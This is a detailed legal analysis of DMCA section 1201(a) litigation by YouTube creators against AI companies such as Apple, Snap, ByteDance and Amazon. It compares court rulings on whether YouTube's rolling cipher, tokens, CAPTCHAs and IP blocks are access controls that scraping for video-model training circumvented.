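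Despite this difference, Section 1201(a) does not require the work itself to be encrypted. It also covers measures that require information or a process to gain access. Apple accepts that a password can be an access control, and the film behind a website's login page may be unencrypted. The creators make the same point when they compare the rolling cipher to a lock on a door.

A technical measure may still control access when access is free. Judge F. Dennis Saylor (2026) considered this point in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, in the record companies' case against Suno in Massachusetts. Suno had argued that DVD encryption actually prohibited access, while YouTube gives everyone access. Saylor wrote that, on that reasoning, the encryption would stop being an access control if the studios gave away a licensed player with every disc. Yet the encryption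 would work exactly as before, and people would still need the authorised player.

A better distinction is who receives the key. DVD manufacturers got decryption keys under licence, but YouTube sends its unscrambling instructions to the browser of anyone who opens a video page. A developer could argue that its download program only used what YouTube had handed out. But that argument is about whether the program bypassed the cipher, so a judge could accept it and still find that the cipher is an access control.

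The second row of the table favours the creators. VidAngel owned discs containing complete copies of the films, which is much more than a YouTube viewer has, but it still had no right to decrypt them in its own way.

The comparison with DVDs therefore depends mostly on whether ordinary playback requires going through the measures. If people could readily watch the videos without doing so, *Lexmark* would be the closer precedent. Saylor also cited a 2020 case in which the Fifth Circuit held that a USB key did not control access to a drilling database because people could open the database with other software, without the key. He saw nothing in the record companies' complaint to suggest a similar way around YouTube's player. Google, which owns YouTube and is not a party to the Apple case, probably holds much of the evidence on this question.

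### Older decisions on Apple's side

Some trial judges have read section 1201(a) as Apple does. In *Hattler v. Ashton* (2017), a federal judge in Los Angeles dismissed a claim over works that were open to the public, holding that the section does not cover technology that lets people access a work but restricts copying. This is the closest Apple comes to a favourable decision on the exact point.

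*Hattler* has two weaknesses as a precedent. The judge issued it in April 2017, a few months before the Ninth Circuit decided *VidAngel*. Also, according to Ted Entertainment, whose lawyers gave the court a copy of the *Hattler* complaint, the plaintiff never described the technical measures on his websites or alleged that visitors encountered them. The plaintiffs in the Apple case, by contrast, describe the five measures over several pages.

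*VidAngel* also undercuts a 2012 decision about the University of California, which had copied DVDs to stream them to students. The judge reasoned that the university had lawful access to its discs, so it could not have circumvented an access control. The Ninth Circuit later rejected the same reasoning when VidAngel used it. Apple also cites *Lasica v. AOL* (2015), in which a photographer had put a picture on the photo-sharing site Flickr with a licence that barred commercial use. He sued under section 1201(b) and did not allege that any technical measure controlled access to the picture.

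In *Coupons v. Stottlemire* (2008), another judge in Seeborg's district dismissed an online coupon company's section 1201(a) claim because it blurred the line between access controls and copy controls. The company had claimed that its security software prevented unauthorised copying. The ruling doesn't bind Seeborg, but it shows that judges can dismiss a claim on this ground.

The older decisions could still matter if the evidence showed that YouTube's measures don't restrict viewing. In *VidAngel*, the Ninth Circuit did not have to decide how the law treats such measures, because nobody could watch the films without decrypting them. Apple could argue that *Hattler* answers that question correctly.

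### What judges have held about YouTube

In their August 2026 brief, the creators' lawyers counted eight decisions against Apple's position. The ByteDance, Apple and Runway rulings came later. Trial courts issued all eleven rulings before any full examination of the evidence.

| Case | Court and date | Are YouTube's measures access controls? |
|---|---|---|
| *Edland v. Basin Electric* | South Dakota, July 2021 | Plausible |
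| *Yout v. RIAA* | Connecticut, September 2022 | Plausible |
| *Cordova v. Huneault* | Northern California, January 2026 | Yes, if they work as alleged |
| *Sony v. Uncharted Labs* (Udio) | New York, April 2026 | Plausible, but left for the evidence |
| *Justice v. Uncharted Labs* (Udio) | New York, May 2026 | Plausible, but left for the evidence |
| *UMG v. Suno* | Massachusetts, 18 August 2026 | Plausible, but left for the evidence |
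| *Ted Entertainment v. Snap* | Los Angeles, 19 August 2026 | Yes, if they work as alleged |
| *Justice v. Suno* | Massachusetts, 20 August 2026 | Claim may proceed |
| *Ted Entertainment v. ByteDance* | Northern California, 2 October 2026 | At least some, plausibly |
| *Ted Entertainment v. Apple* | Northern California, 9 October 2026 | Claim may proceed; public viewing is no bar |
| Runway case | New York, 2026 | Claim may proceed |

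#### Judges who decided the legal point

Judge André Birotte went furthest, in the same creators' suit against Snap. MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) reported that Snap must face the claims, and Ted Entertainment quotes the reasoning. Snap had argued, as Apple did, that the videos were freely accessible and that YouTube's measures only restricted downloads. Birotte answered that YouTube runs "background authentication and authorization processes" before it delivers a video, which ensures that people reach the work only through its own streaming system. He also thought it didn't matter that the cipher might restrict downloading too, since one measure can restrict both access and downloading.

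Birotte concluded that the creators had sufficiently alleged that each of the five measures is an access control. He assumed that YouTube works as the creators say, which Snap can still try to disprove. But a judge who follows his reasoning will reject the argument that free viewing alone defeats the claim.

In *Cordova v. Huneault*, a dispute between people who run YouTube channels, a judge in Seeborg's district held that measures restricting access to "downloadable files" are enough for a claim under section 1201(a), which is also the creators' argument about files. Apple's lawyers described the decision as treating any measure meant to prevent unauthorised downloading as an access control, and the creators called that a mischaracterisation. The two descriptions are fairly close, though, because on most streaming services, measures that prevent downloading work by blocking access to the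 downloadable file.

The judge in *Yout v. RIAA* used similar reasoning in 2022, though the parties' roles were reversed. Yout runs a website that saves copies of YouTube videos, which is called stream ripping. According to *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers* (Van der Sar, 2025), Yout sued for a declaration that it was not breaking the law after the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) had many of Yout's links removed from Google's search results. As the plaintiff, Yout had to allege facts showing that it did not circumvent an access control, and the judge found that it had failed to do so. He relied on a dictionary definition of access that included the ability to obtain something, and the creators now quote that definition against Apple.

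As the creators describe *Edland*, the judge accepted that the defendant had bypassed YouTube's measures because the plaintiff alleged that the defendant had copied and distributed the videos without permission. This reasoning does not explain why the measures control access, so the case adds little on that question.

#### Judges who left it for the evidence

In *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, Judge Alvin Hellerstein (2026) let the record companies' claim against Udio proceed without deciding whether YouTube's rolling cipher was an access control or a copy control. Udio (2025) had argued that the companies' own description of the cipher showed it to be a copy control, and that the only contrary decision had not addressed the distinction. The companies replied that the cipher was both, and compared it to DVD encryption.

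Hellerstein wrote that the complaint did not explain YouTube's measures well enough for him to classify them, or to say whether the differences from DVDs mattered. For the time being, it was enough that the companies had plausibly alleged measures that "regulate access". Udio can repeat its argument once there is evidence. The creators' lawyers report that the judge in *Justice v. Uncharted Labs*, a separate suit against Udio led by the country musician Tony Justice, ruled the same way five weeks later.

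Saylor also left open in *UMG v. Suno* whether YouTube's cipher controls access or only copying, but he decided more of the legal questions. The record companies had asked to add a section 1201(a) claim after Suno disclosed that it had downloaded audio from YouTube. Suno said the claim would be futile because anyone can stream the recordings for free. Saylor held that free access does not, on its own, show that the cipher fails to control access. The relevant question is how people stream the videos, and he thought it reasonable to infer that the player has to decrypt the file address to play anything.

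He then called for a factual record on whether that inference is correct. Suno can still win on the question of access versus copying, but probably only by showing that ordinary viewers don't depend on the cipher. Udio has more room to argue, because Hellerstein did not say whether free viewing would be enough.

The creators told Seeborg that courts had "uniformly rejected" Apple's arguments. This describes the outcomes accurately but the reasoning less accurately, because Hellerstein postponed the question and Saylor postponed part of it. The creators' brief also counts *Justice v. Suno*, decided two days after Saylor's order, as a refusal to dismiss the same kind of claim, but it does not quote the *Suno* judge on the difference between access and copying.

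#### ByteDance, Apple and Runway

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled against ByteDance in the same district a week before the Apple decision. The suit concerns training data for models such as MagicVideo, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026). Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports that she found it plausible that ByteDance had circumvented "at least some" of YouTube's protections. If she was applying section 1201(a), she must have found it plausible that at least one of those protections controls access. She may have had doubts about others, or seen no need to go through all five.

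Sostav.ru reported that Seeborg relied on YouTube's playback system, which seems close to Birotte's reasoning. It is unclear whether Seeborg classified each measure or left some to be decided on the evidence. If he adopted Birotte's reasoning, Apple will mostly have to dispute how YouTube works. If he took Hellerstein's approach, Apple can return to the black box and the glass box later.

The Runway decision is the least informative of the three on this issue. Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* reports that a New York judge found the allegations sufficient at this stage, but not how the judge classified YouTube's measures.

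A New York ruling about a different website also favours the creators. Reddit had sued the scraping company SerpApi and the AI company Perplexity over Reddit posts taken from Google's search results. The judge held that bot checks on those results are access controls even though people can see the same posts freely, as Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains. He dismissed Reddit's separate claim under section 1201(b), which covers copy controls, because the checks control access. This suggests he thought a measure could be an access control or a copy control, but not both. The Ninth Circuit's view in *VidAngel*, that one measure can be both, is better for creators who say YouTube's measures block both streaming and downloading.

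### The pending appeal in Yout

Yout appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, which heard argument on 5 February 2024. One judge said the case had "big stakes", according to Law360's *Yout LLC v. Recording Industry Association of America, Inc*. Yout argues, much as Apple does, that the videos are open to anyone with a browser, so there is no access control to circumvent. The RIAA answers that permission to stream a video does not include permission to save it, Van der Sar reported in November 2025.

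The appeal was still undecided in spring 2026, when Yout told the court that a new Supreme Court ruling involving the internet provider Cox supported its case. TorrentFreak's *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court's Cox Ruling Helps Its Case; RIAA Disagrees* described the main issue as whether section 1201 protects the rolling cipher and whether Yout circumvents it. The creators' brief of 24 August 2026 cites the 2022 ruling in the case but mentions no decision on appeal.

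If the Second Circuit decides whether the cipher controls access or only copying, its ruling would bind the New York judges in the Udio and Runway cases. Hellerstein has said the parties may raise such a ruling with him. Seeborg would not have to follow it, because California is in the Ninth Circuit, but Apple or the creators would cite it. The Second Circuit could instead rule more narrowly and decide only whether Yout's complaint alleged enough for the case to proceed.

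## When is a technical measure "required", and when is it bypassed?

The creators could still lose their case even if they win the argument over access and copying. Apple also argues that ordinary viewers never have to deal with YouTube's measures, and that nothing it allegedly did to those measures was circumvention. Another difficulty is that the law refers to the copyright owner's authority, but YouTube installs the measures on videos that the creators own. This problem helped defeat a similar lawsuit by Google in July 2026.

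### The "ordinary course" requirement

A measure is an access control only if it requires information, a process or a treatment "in the ordinary course of its operation". Apple argues that this means every viewer must encounter the measure and take some step, such as typing a password, before seeing the work. It compares an access control to a gate that starts closed, and says YouTube's gate starts open and closes only on a few people who behave unusually.

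But the phrase is about how the measure ordinarily operates, and a measure can operate on every visit without the visitor noticing. Someone who stays logged in to a paid film site doesn't type a password each time, but the site still checks for a paying account before showing a film.

#### Checks that run in the background

The rolling cipher, the session links and the proof-of-origin tokens fit the creators' reading well. The creators allege in their amended complaint that YouTube applies the cipher to every playback of every video by every requester. Ted Entertainment argues that the player's background activity is a "process" under the statute, even though the viewer does nothing.

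Judge Birotte agreed in the Snap case. He held that an access control doesn't have to be a paywall, a password prompt or anything else that makes the user "affirmatively interact with a visible barrier". He considered whether the measures, when they work normally, require authorised information or an authorised process before anyone can get to a video.

Two of Apple's examples support him. Its lawyers present DVD encryption as a true access control, but people watching a DVD never handle the decryption keys, because the player applies them. They also cite *MDY v. Blizzard*, where Warden, the program that controlled access to the live game world, scanned players' computers automatically.

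If the file addresses turned out to be static and open, as Apple says, the cipher would fail this requirement too.

#### Checks that few viewers meet

IP blocks and CAPTCHA tests are harder for the creators to rely on, because most people who watch Fisher's lesson never face either. Apple points out that the amended complaint describes IP blocking as a condition on "continued access", which implies the user already had access. Apple also quotes *Nimmer on Copyright*, a leading treatise, for the view that the DMCA does not protect technology designed to "discriminate between categories of users". Marybeth Peters of the Copyright Office told Congress that the "ordinary course" wording excludes technology that controls access only by accident or when someone uses it in an unusual way.

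Peters's remark helps Apple less than it seems to. A CAPTCHA that stops automated traffic is operating in the ordinary course, even if most visitors never trigger it. The creators compare these measures to a burglar alarm, which also operates in the ordinary course when it stays silent for the homeowner. They also allege that YouTube checks the IP address at the start of every request, which would mean that everyone goes through the check, even though few are refused.

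*MDY* favours the creators here too. The Ninth Circuit said an access control can block people at the start and can also revoke their access later if a second check shows they were not authorised. Trial judges in California have treated CAPTCHA tests as access controls since at least *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007).

*Reddit v. SerpApi* provides more recent support. The case concerns SearchGuard, which Google launched in January 2025 to stop programs from collecting its search results in bulk. SearchGuard checks the source of each search query. If it doesn't recognise the source, it sends either a CAPTCHA or a piece of code that an ordinary browser can answer without the user noticing. According to Loeb & Loeb, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan held that SearchGuard could be an access control, and compared it to facial recognition that opens a house door for residents but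 not for other visitors. The comparison is a good answer to the passage from *Nimmer*, since many locks exist to let some people in and keep others out.

Apple's closest precedent is *CouponCabin v. Savings.com* (2016), from Indiana. A coupon website blocked the server companies that its rivals were using to copy its listings, and the rivals switched to other servers. The judge dismissed the section 1201(a) claim because the site remained open to anyone whose server it had not blocked. The creators say the judge simply thought the blocking was ineffective, but that is hard to reconcile with their argument, taken from *MDY*, that an access control need not be strong.

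Apple also cites a 2024 Copyright Office report on exemptions to section 1201. The Office concluded that some measures Apple considers comparable do not control access, because they require users to refrain from certain conduct and don't require any information or process. This reasoning fits a plain limit on the number of requests, but not a CAPTCHA, which requires the user to supply an answer. The Office also said it had only a "thin record" on changing IP addresses.

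IP blocking is therefore the weakest of the creators' five examples under this requirement. The creators do not need it if the cipher or the tokens qualify.

### What counts as circumvention

Apple argues that only an active step comparable to breaking a code counts as circumvention. It says the broader verbs in the definition, such as "avoid" and "bypass", should take their meaning from the definition's two examples, descrambling and decrypting. Section 1201(b) has its own definition, which uses the same verbs without the two examples, and Apple says Congress must have intended a difference.

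Some New York judges have used a similar standard. In *LivePerson v. 24/7 Customer* (2015), one held that people circumvent a measure only when they actively do something that "disables or voids" it. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the statute, which lists "avoid" and "bypass" as well as "deactivate" and "impair". A driver who takes a side street avoids a roadblock without disabling it. If only disabling counted, "avoid" and "bypass" would add almost nothing to the other two words.

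The creators argue that they would meet even the stricter standard, because everything they accuse Apple of doing was an active step. The examples below are ordered from conduct that is fairly safe for a developer to conduct that is much riskier.

#### Ignoring a robots.txt notice

A robots.txt file lists the pages of a website that its owner wants automated programs not to visit, but a program can ordinarily ignore it. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, Mashable and IGN, accused OpenAI of disregarding these files when it collected articles for training. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the circumvention claim in December 2025 in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman described this in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* as the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation.

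Stein gave two reasons, either of which would have been enough. First, a robots.txt file does not control access to a page, just as a "keep off the grass" sign does not control access to a lawn. Second, a program that disregards an instruction has not circumvented anything. He distinguished a 2007 Pennsylvania case in which a robots.txt file actually prevented people from viewing old pages in the Wayback Machine, a web archive.

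Apple says it, too, merely ignored YouTube's measures. The comparison fits the cipher and the tokens poorly because, according to the creators, a developer who ignored them would get no video.

#### Using someone else's valid password

In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), Berkshire got into a competitor's online service with a password that the competitor had issued to someone else. A New York judge held that this was not circumvention. The password system had worked as its owner intended, and Berkshire had bypassed only the permission it needed to use the system.

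A judge in Seeborg's district applied the same idea in *Adobe v. A&S Electronics* (2015), dismissing a claim over the unauthorised distribution of genuine serial keys for Adobe's software. Apple acknowledges that some courts have ruled the other way, but calls them a distinct minority.

Ted Entertainment replies that the keys in *Adobe* were genuine and unmodified, while Apple allegedly took credentials that YouTube's player had generated and used them outside the player. The creators also quote Judge Saylor's remark in the Suno case that permission to use an authorised process "is not the subject of" section 1201(a)(1). They take this to mean that using valid credentials does not disprove circumvention. But the remark could help Apple as much as the creators, because the court in *I.M.S.* also treated using an authorised process without permission as not covered by the law.

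#### Requesting a file with a valid link

Someone who receives a working link from YouTube and opens it has not bypassed anything. Apple treats renewed links the same way, and *I.M.S.* and *Adobe* support that view if YouTube knowingly deals with whatever program makes the request.

The creators allege that Apple's software produced the requests outside the player. If so, the link worked because the software had already dealt with the cipher, and a judge would have to decide whether that earlier step was circumvention.

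*Google v. SerpApi* raised the separate problem of reusing credentials from another session. SerpApi, which sells access to Google's search results, allegedly had one browser pass the SearchGuard test and then shared the authorisation with browsers that had never taken it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who sits in the same district as Seeborg, found that Google had adequately alleged circumvention but dismissed the suit on 20 July 2026 for other reasons, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026).

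This is close to what the creators say Apple did with YouTube's tokens. In a motion filed eight days after the Google ruling, Apple argued that its case was different because SerpApi's browsers only looked authorised, whereas YouTube had actually authorised Apple's requests. Whether that distinction holds depends on what the tokens are for. If they are meant to show that a request comes from the player, as the creators allege, a token sent by another program gives a false impression even when YouTube issued it.

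#### Changing IP addresses

In the amended complaint, the creators compare changing IP addresses to returning to a checkpoint in a new disguise after being turned away. Apple answers that it came back like any other user and YouTube let it in. Apple cites *DISH Network v. World Cable* (2012), in which a New York judge held that lying to get someone to open a door may break other laws but is not circumvention. In its 2024 report, the Copyright Office also doubted that changing IP addresses was circumvention.

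The two SerpApi rulings favour the creators. Gonzalez Rogers appeared to accept that misrepresenting the device, software or location behind a query may be circumvention. Apple calls this dicta, meaning it was not necessary to the result. Engelmayer's finding in the Reddit case was necessary to the result, because he let the circumvention claims go ahead. According to Loeb & Loeb, Reddit alleged that SerpApi's tool hid where its requests came from by using proxies (intermediary computers) and falsely described the software making them.

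One way to reconcile these rulings with *I.M.S.* is to look at what each measure checks. A password system checks whether the password is correct, and Berkshire used a correct one. SearchGuard checks whether a query comes from a person's browser, and SerpApi's tool allegedly made its queries look as if they did when they didn't.

Changing IP addresses could count as either complying with YouTube's measure or bypassing it. If YouTube only limits how many requests each address may send, a new address that stays within the limit complies. If YouTube is trying to exclude a particular requester, a new address hides that requester's identity. Timing may matter too, since switching addresses after a block looks more like a bypass than using many addresses from the start and never being blocked. The creators allege that Apple switched addresses after being blocked, and their description of its many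 virtual machines suggests that it also used many addresses from the start.

Neither SerpApi ruling shows that changing addresses would be enough on its own, since SerpApi allegedly disguised its queries in several ways at once.

#### Imitating YouTube's player

The creators' best example is the alleged use of yt-dlp or similar software to solve the rolling cipher without YouTube's player. Ted Entertainment argues this amounts to descrambling a scrambled work. Since YouTube scrambles only the video's address, "avoid" or "bypass" would describe the conduct more accurately.

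*Disney v. VidAngel* is a strong precedent for the creators against Apple's argument that the software only generated valid requests. VidAngel's software decrypted DVDs correctly, and the Ninth Circuit still thought the company had probably circumvented the encryption, so a correct result does not rule out circumvention.

A developer could still argue that YouTube, unlike the film studios, gives its unscrambling instructions to everyone, so running them in another program does not bypass the cipher. The creators would answer that YouTube supplied the instructions for use in its own player. This is probably Apple's best remaining argument about the cipher, and none of the decisions described here settles how much the difference between YouTube and the studios matters.

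#### The rulings on ByteDance, Apple and Runway

Law360 reported that Judge Corley's finding against ByteDance covered "at least some" of YouTube's protections. She must therefore have thought that at least one of the alleged methods went beyond disregarding a measure or complying with it. The Apple and Runway rulings support the same inference, because a claim under section 1201(a) can't go ahead without plausible circumvention. The outcomes that MediaPost and Law360 reported don't make clear which methods those two judges had in mind.

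### Why Google lost and Reddit did not

Google and Reddit both sued over the SearchGuard system, accusing SerpApi of defeating it in much the same way. The two judges ruled eleven days apart and agreed about circumvention, but they reached different results, mainly because the cases differed in what content SearchGuard protected and who had agreed to its use.

| | *Google v. SerpApi*, 20 July 2026 | *Reddit v. SerpApi*, 31 July 2026 |
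|---|---|---|
| Works behind SearchGuard | Search results, some with licensed images | Reddit posts and comments in search results |
| Are the works copyrighted? | Often not | Plausibly, at least in part |
| Did the owners authorise SearchGuard? | Google alleged too little | Plausibly |
| Circumvention | Adequately alleged | Adequately alleged |
| Result | Claims dismissed, some with permission to refile | Section 1201(a) claims proceed |

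Section 1201(a) protects only copyrighted works. Google had described its results as arrangements of public information, "often" accompanied by a Knowledge Panel, a box of facts that may include a licensed picture. PPC Land reports that Gonzalez Rogers permanently dismissed the claims over results without copyrighted content, because SearchGuard did not control access to anything the law protects there. She did not base this on the results being free to view.

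The pictures in the Knowledge Panels could be copyrighted, but Google doesn't own them. Gonzalez Rogers held that an access control must operate with the copyright owner's authority. Google said its licences to display the pictures implied that authority, but it gave no facts about their terms. She allowed Google to try again on this part of the claim.

Reddit had both things that Google lacked. Engelmayer found it plausible that at least some of the excerpts in the search results were creative enough to be protected by copyright. SerpApi had argued that the excerpts were too short. According to Loeb & Loeb, however, he limited the rule against copyrighting short phrases to things like names and slogans.

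Reddit also gave details of its agreement with Google, including limits on how Google may use the posts and a duty to protect them from unauthorised access. Shopifreaks' *Reddit's DMCA case against SerpApi and Perplexity survives dismissal* (2026) reported that Engelmayer contrasted these specific terms with Google's bare statement that it held licences. The website internetcases concludes that businesses that put a partner's authority to use protective technology in writing may be better placed to sue when someone bypasses it.

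Perplexity, an AI company, allegedly used a tool that SerpApi had built. Engelmayer found it plausible that Perplexity was itself a circumventor, because it set the parameters and ran the queries. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that collects videos with yt-dlp, even though other people wrote the program.

Google filed an amended complaint on 10 August. It now relies on four sources of authority, including agreements with an unnamed rights holder that date back to 2017, according to Shopifreaks' *SerpApi moves to dismiss Google's amended DMCA complaint* (2026). SerpApi (2026) moved to dismiss again two weeks later, arguing that Google still had not plausibly alleged that any copyright owner authorised SearchGuard. The court set a hearing for 29 September.

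### Whose authority counts on YouTube

Under section 1201(a), an access control must require information or a process applied with the copyright owner's authority, and circumvention must take place without that authority. Both requirements matter in the Apple case because the creators own the videos but YouTube designs and runs every measure.

#### Authority for the lock

The creators are in a better position than Google was because they are suing over their own videos, which are much more likely to be copyrighted than a page of search results. They also have a direct agreement with the platform. Engelmayer had to trace authority from Reddit's users to Reddit, and from Reddit to Google, but on YouTube it passes directly from the creator to YouTube.

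That agreement is YouTube's standard terms of service, which creators accept without negotiating. Fisher did not choose the rolling cipher and can't switch it off for his lesson. A developer could argue that Fisher only tolerated the measures and never authorised them. Reddit (2026) faced a similar objection and argued that copyright owners need no role in designing, setting up or operating a measure. Engelmayer similarly held that the owner need not approve the particular measure, as long as it has broadly authorised measures to control access.

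Gonzalez Rogers wanted more detail than Google had given her, but the creators can probably provide it. YouTube's terms are public, and the creators allege that the terms describe the technical measures and ban unauthorised downloading. The two SerpApi rulings don't bind every judge, and Seeborg is free to disagree with both. Still, Apple's three main grounds did not include a claim that the creators had never authorised YouTube's measures.

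The two SerpApi judges also held that people other than copyright owners may sue, because the DMCA gives a claim to "any person injured" by a violation. In principle, Google could bring its own claim over YouTube downloads if it showed that the creators had authorised its measures.

#### Authority to get past it

Apple also relies on the terms of service, arguing that it was an authorised user because they require creators to license other YouTube users to access their videos. But the published licence covers only access through YouTube's service and uses that its features allow, such as playback and embedding. *VidAngel* also makes it difficult to argue that permission to watch a work in one way is permission to get it in another.

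Breaking YouTube's rules does not by itself prove circumvention, because the definition refers to the authority of the copyright owner, and YouTube usually isn't the owner. Suppose Fisher gave a developer permission to take his lesson from YouTube by any technical means. The developer might still break its contract with YouTube by using yt-dlp, but under the wording of the definition this would not be circumvention, because the developer would have the owner's authority.

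## The creators' lawsuits compared, and the proof each needs

Video creators make much the same legal arguments about YouTube's measures in every suit, but their evidence varies widely. Apple's researchers named one of their datasets in a published paper, while Amazon has said only that it used "open source datasets" among other sources. To win, the creators must prove that the company they are suing took their own videos from YouTube. They must also show that this harmed them, or a federal court can't hear the case.

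### The suits so far

Ted Entertainment, Matt Fisher and Golfholics have sued seven companies: Nvidia, Meta, ByteDance, Snap, OpenAI, Apple and Amazon (The Next Web, 2026). They filed the first suit in November 2025 and the last three on one day in April 2026. Nicole Chmura, a Californian who reviews her trips on the YouTube channel Let's Go Team, brought a separate proposed class action against Snap. Other YouTube users sued Runway. The last column gives each case's status in early December 2026.

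| Defendant | Model | Court and judge | Filed | Evidence or allegation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | A video generator | Northern California, Davila | 26 November 2025 | Millions of alleged downloads | No reported ruling |
| ByteDance | MagicVideo | Northern California, Corley | 23 December 2025 | Alleged use of HD-VILA-100M | Judge denied dismissal, 2 October |
| Meta | A video generator | Northern California, Tigar | 23 December 2025 | Same core allegation | No reported ruling |
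| Snap (Ted Entertainment) | A video generator | Los Angeles, Birotte | 23 January 2026 | Snap built Panda-70M | Judge denied dismissal, 19 August |
| Snap (Chmura) | A video generator | Los Angeles, Birotte | 18 February 2026 | Snap built Panda-70M | Joined to the suit above |
| OpenAI | Sora | Northern California, Freeman | 3 April 2026 | Alleged automated downloading | Hearing date of 17 December |
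| Apple | "Apple AI Video" | Northern California, Seeborg | 3 April 2026 | Apple's paper names Panda-70M | Judge denied dismissal, 9 October |
| Amazon | Nova Reel | Seattle, Whitehead | 3 April 2026 | Inference from Amazon's description of its data | No reported ruling |
| Runway | A video generator | New York | Not reported | Alleged scraping of users' videos | Judge denied dismissal, reported in early November |

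The Nvidia case is the oldest. Nvidia asked Judge Edward Davila to dismiss it in its *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which gave a hearing date of 28 May. Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in the OpenAI case on 24 August, cites rulings against Snap, Suno and Udio but none against Nvidia or Meta, so the creators had probably not won a ruling against either company by then.

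Amendments may explain some of the delay. The creators' early complaints described YouTube's measures only in general terms. After ByteDance challenged that description, the creators amended their complaint against the company in April to name five measures, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Video creator Ted Entertainment now alleges YouTube videos have not just 1* (2026). The site expected similar changes in the other suits, and each amendment usually leads to new briefs.

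Amazon moved to dismiss the creators' lawsuit in June. The creators amended their complaint, and Amazon (2026) filed a second motion to dismiss in July. Under the Seattle court's calendar, Judge Jamal Whitehead could rule on that motion from 25 August.

In Los Angeles, Judge Birotte combined the two Snap suits, as the parties had agreed. He appointed one lawyer from each group of plaintiffs to lead the case for the proposed class, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Chmura v Snap*.

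Judge Beth Labson Freeman has the next scheduled hearing, on OpenAI's motion. She sits in the same district as Corley and Seeborg, who ruled for the creators in October, but she doesn't have to follow their rulings.

### Linking a company to the videos

Section 1201(a) bans the act of circumvention. It does not ban training a model on footage that someone else obtained by circumvention. A creator therefore has to prove a chain of facts about each defendant:

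1. The company had a collection of footage that included the creator's videos.
2. The company, or someone acting for it, downloaded those videos from YouTube.
3. The downloading bypassed an access control that was working at the time.
4. It happened in the United States, and recently enough for the creator to sue.

Evidence about training mostly concerns the first fact. It may support the second, since the footage had to come from somewhere, but it has little bearing on the others.

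#### Snap built the dataset

The creators' evidence is strongest against Snap, because Snap's researchers made Panda-70M and needed the footage to cut and caption the clips. Snap's published download code doesn't prove how Snap got its own copies, but it gives the creators something specific to ask about.

Ted Entertainment (2026) and Chmura (2026), in *Class Action Complaint*, both allege that Snap scraped YouTube to train its AI models. They don't need to prove the training, because if Snap circumvented an access control to assemble a research dataset, it broke the law even if it never trained a commercial model on it. Snap could argue that someone outside the company did the downloading, since a few of the researchers who made the Panda-70M dataset worked elsewhere.

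Chmura's videos are less directly linked to Snap than the other plaintiffs' are. She says that at least one of her videos is in HD-VILA-100M, the Microsoft dataset from which Snap made Panda-70M. If Snap left that video out of Panda-70M, she would need other evidence that Snap had downloaded it. Ted Entertainment and the two golf channels say that hundreds of their videos are in the two datasets, according to *Content Creators Claim Snap Wrongfully 'Scrapes' Content From YouTube to Train AI*.

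#### Apple used a dataset that someone else built

Apple's paper shows that its researchers had footage from Panda-70M, but not who downloaded it. This difference matters more for Apple than for Snap because other people had already downloaded the videos by the time Apple's researchers used Panda-70M. Apple could in principle have received a copy from one of them and trained on the creators' videos without accessing YouTube.

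That is possible, but the creators' explanation is simpler. Snap distributed a list and a download program, and a company that wanted the footage would ordinarily have run that program or one like it. Seeborg did not have to decide which explanation was true, and he evidently thought the link plausible enough for the case to continue.

#### ByteDance says the creators describe someone else's acts

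The creators allege that ByteDance trained MagicVideo on HD-VILA-100M and downloaded the videos with yt-dlp while changing IP addresses. In its first motion to dismiss, ByteDance (2026) argued that Microsoft's researchers had compiled the dataset and other people had written the download program, so the creators had described only ByteDance's "downstream use of materials after circumvention has occurred".

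This argument is incomplete because HD-VILA-100M contains no video files, as ByteDance's lawyers acknowledged in the same brief. Anyone who trained on the footage still had to get it. Judge Engelmayer's ruling on Perplexity suggests that a company is responsible for running a download program even if someone else wrote the code.

ByteDance made similar arguments against the amended complaint in July, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Bytedance seeks to dismiss 1st amended complaint of Ted Entertainment* (2026). Corley found in October that the creators had plausibly alleged circumvention by ByteDance itself, Law360 reported. This suggests that a creator can get past a motion to dismiss by alleging that the company used an index dataset and explaining why that would have required downloading the footage.

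#### Amazon says the creators are guessing

Ted Entertainment's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) relies on a public document about Nova Reel, Amazon's commercial video generator. In it, Amazon says it trained the model on "licensed and proprietary data, open source datasets, and publicly available data where appropriate". The creators have no paper in which Amazon names a YouTube dataset.

The creators reason that developers of video models rely on a small group of well-known datasets, so Amazon must have meant those. They name four datasets, all lists of YouTube videos. The last column below totals the plaintiffs' own counts for their four channels.

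| Dataset | YouTube videos listed | Plaintiffs' videos |
|---|---|---|
| HD-VILA-100M | 3,098,462 | 495 |
| HD-VG-130M | 1,549,408 | 330 |
| Panda-70M | 3.8 million | 508 |
| HowTo100M | 1,238,911 | 29 |

Amazon's lawyers responded in June that the creators had failed to connect the company to these datasets and that their allegations were "entirely speculative" (Varona, 2026, *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*).

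Amazon has a fair point, because a developer can use open source datasets of photographs or stock footage that have nothing to do with YouTube. Amazon also mentioned licensed and proprietary data. The creators overstate their evidence when they write that Amazon admitted training on "industry-standard machine learning datasets collected from the web", because those words don't appear in the passage they quote.

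The licences for HD-VILA-100M, HD-VG-130M and Panda-70M limit the datasets to academic or non-commercial research, but Amazon charges customers for each second of video that Nova Reel makes. The creators see this as evidence that Amazon knowingly broke the licence terms. The restrictions also make it even harder to infer that Amazon used the datasets, because its lawyers might have told its engineers not to.

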